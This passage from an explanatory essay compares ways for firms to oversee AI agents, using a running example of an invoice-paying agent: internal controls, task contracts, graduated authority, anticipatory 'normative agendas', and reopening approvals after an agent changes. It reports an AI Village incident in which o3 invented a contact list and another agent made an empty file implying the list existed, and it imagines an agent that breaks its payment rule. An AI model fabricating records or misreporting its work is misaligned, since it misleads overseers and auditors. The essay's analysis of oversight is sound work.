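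A long record also makes the firm slow to react. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate to 5%, and the firm withdraws authority when the estimate for the whole record passes 1%. Even if the firm discovers every error on the same day, the estimate passes 1% only on the fifth day, after 250 errors. If the firm counts only the latest 1,000 invoices, it reacts on the first day. It can use the short record to withdraw authority and the long one to extend it.

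### Ordinary controls, extended to AI agents

Firms have always had to get dependable results from undependable people. Reid and colleagues find that several of their methods suit AI agents as well. A firm can give each role only the permissions it needs, separate starting an act from approving it, keep an audit trail and investigate suppliers before relying on them. Other methods rest on assumptions that hold for people but not for AI agents:

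| Ordinary control | What it assumes | Why it fails with AI agents | What Reid and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer problems to a supervisor | Problems arrive at human speed | Referrals pile up | Cap each reviewer's load, and pause less important agents when it is full |
| Spread work over several people | People make different mistakes | Copies of one agent share its flaws | Inject faults into the whole system and see whether they spread |
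| Discipline whoever is at fault | The person stays and fears the penalty | Agents come and go and fear nothing | Log each copy under its own identity and name a person who answers for it |
| Read the correspondence | Staff write so that others understand | Agents' messages may become hard to follow | Require fixed forms for messages between agents |

Fixed forms also prevent ordinary misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. If the form's field for the delivery note is empty, the receiving agent has to ask instead of assuming that the goods arrived.

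Audit trails need more protection than the list of transferable methods suggests. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, AI agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while organising an event. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. An auditor relying on the files could have made the same mistake. The invoice department should therefore mark who created each record and on what evidence, and payments should depend on records that the agents can't create.

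Internal controls also cover only the firm's own systems. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may think it controls a whole system when it doesn't. If a supplier starts using its own AI agent to send invoices and replies, the purchasing agent is dealing with software that nobody in the firm can inspect or stop.

### Approval once or supervision all the time

Public authorities have strict internal controls, so they offer a hint of how well such controls adapt to AI agents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, 2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Oversight of digital projects was well established only where the law required it. Separate units for areas such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at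 certain events, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and generally did not treat oversight as continuous after approval.

The interviewees often described relations with these units as adversarial. Some had cut back their projects before asking for approval. Interviewees who had worked in teams that included the oversight staff reported more successful projects.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents need continuous supervision, and that much of it should move to the departments that use them, with some central coordination. But their interviewees reported that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw extra duties as a burden. These departments are therefore poorly prepared to supervise the agents. The study is small, and its interviewees came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated. They described existing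 digital projects, from which the study infers its conclusions about AI agents.

In the invoice department, the IT security and data protection officers might approve the purchasing agent in March. In June the vendor updates the model, and in September the firm connects the agent to a second bank. If nobody treats these changes as a new project, the March approval still covers an agent that is now quite different. The firm can at least list the events that reopen an approval, such as a model update, a new tool, a new data source or a large rise in volume.

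### Reasons fixed in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "normative agenda" to fill the gap that ordinary controls leave between one-off approval and checking every act. Before the agent starts, the principal writes down the rules, constraints and values that should guide it, and when it must call a person. The agent then works without approval for each step. Afterwards the principal inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

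Managers have long delegated to people by setting goals in advance and judging results later. Baum and colleagues argue that this works because an employee absorbs the firm's unwritten aims through training and conversation. An AI agent may not absorb them, so whoever delegates to it has to make them explicit. They distinguish reasons close to an act, such as the due date on an invoice, from more remote ones, such as the firm's wish to treat small suppliers fairly. An agent can respond perfectly to the first kind of reason while ignoring the second.

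Under one philosophical test, a system tracks a reason only if it would act differently if the reason were different. The firm can test its purchasing agent by giving it the same invoice twice, once from a small supplier and once from a large one. If the agent schedules both payments for day 60, the last day the contract allows, it isn't tracking the firm's promise to small suppliers.

Baum and colleagues name four ways in which the arrangement can fail, each of which points to a different person or body. In the invoice department, they might look like this:

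- Specification: the director forgets to include the promise to small suppliers.
- Translation: a technician turns the promise into an instruction to pay small suppliers "promptly", without a number of days.
- Compliance: the agent has the correct rule and pays on day 60 anyway.
- Inspection: the log shows the late payments and the manager doesn't look.

They also hold that the principal is morally responsible for what the agent does, even when the principal is not at fault, because the principal had the chance to take precautions. This makes it harder for an executive to shift responsibility to the person who signed, but it does not by itself decide who pays.

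The proposal is a philosophical argument and includes no experiment. As with any contract, nobody can foresee every case. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk of an illusion of control, and a long agenda that nobody tests would be an example. Inspection, like any review after the fact, works best when the firm can undo the action, so the escalation conditions should cover actions it cannot undo.

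### The designs side by side

| | Task contracts | Administrative-law model | Graduated authority | Extended internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds formal authority | Whoever hands over the task, at each link | The director, who delegates by rule | The firm, which sets the policy | Managers, according to their posts |
| What limits scope | The terms of each contract | A guiding principle and reserved questions | Current risk and past results | Permissions for each role, and the agenda |
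| How review keeps pace | Parts small enough to check; simple tasks exempt | Reviewers examine rules instead of cases | The weight adjusts automatically | Caps on workload, and priority for risky cases |
| Who checks | The delegator, a third party or a panel | Auditors, and people who complain | Software, against a reference process | A second agent, the manager and auditors |
| Who answers | Each party to the one above it | The agency for its reasons, the director for the rule | Left open | A named person for each agent |
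| How authority ends | The contract ends and access tokens lapse | The director changes the rule | The weight falls to zero | The firm revokes access and stops any agents the agent started |
| Evidence | None for the whole design | Long use with officials, none with AI agents | Simulations and a replay of market data | Long use with people, six interviews, and incidents with AI agents |

Two cases show how differently the designs fail. In the first, a dishonest supplier bills for goods it never delivered and attaches forged delivery notes. A task contract that accepts the note as proof lets the payment through. The administrative-law model also lets it through, because the file is complete, the agent's stated reason is true and nobody complains. So does graduated authority, because the agent earned its limit with honest suppliers. The payment is stopped by an old-fashioned control, the warehouse's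 own record of deliveries, which neither the supplier nor the agent can edit.

In the second case, the director tells the agent to improve cash flow, and it starts paying small suppliers on day 60. Every payment is lawful and passes its contract check, so the agent's record shows no errors and its authority may grow. Internal controls find no breach of permissions unless the agenda contains the promise. The administrative-law model works best here, because a change that affects 200 invoices a day needs the director's explicit approval, and the suppliers have a place to object.

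### Combining them

The designs govern different things, so a firm can combine them if it decides which one prevails when they conflict. The administrative-law model suits the top level, where the director sets the principle and reserves certain decisions. Internal controls separate duties within the department, and contracts apply where work leaves the firm. Graduated authority can widen the agent's scope over time, but only within fixed limits, so that even an excellent record never lets the agent change bank details.

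Some conflicts between the designs remain. Contracts split tasks into parts, so the firm should attach its agenda to every contract and check a sample of finished payments against it. Contracts pass liability down to vendors and subcontractors, while internal controls make a named person inside the firm responsible. The firm needs both, because a claim against the vendor recovers money but does not correct the department's instructions.

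The combination also takes time. In the earlier example, the agent may decide 11 of the 60 doubtful invoices a day, so the finance manager reviews the other 49. If she adds 10 random payments and 10 invoices with planted errors, the 69 reviews take 414 minutes and leave her 66 minutes a day to inspect logs, hear objections and revise the agenda. Judging the random payments before she sees the agent's decision also keeps her skills in practice, which Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both recommend.

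If the volume doubles, 98 doubtful invoices a day will fall outside the agent's scope, and she can review only 80 invoices a day in total. Even if a good record on fuel surcharges lets the agent take over 30 of them, the other 68 and the 20 checks would give her 88 reviews a day and leave no time for the agenda. The firm would have to hire a second reviewer or let some invoices wait.
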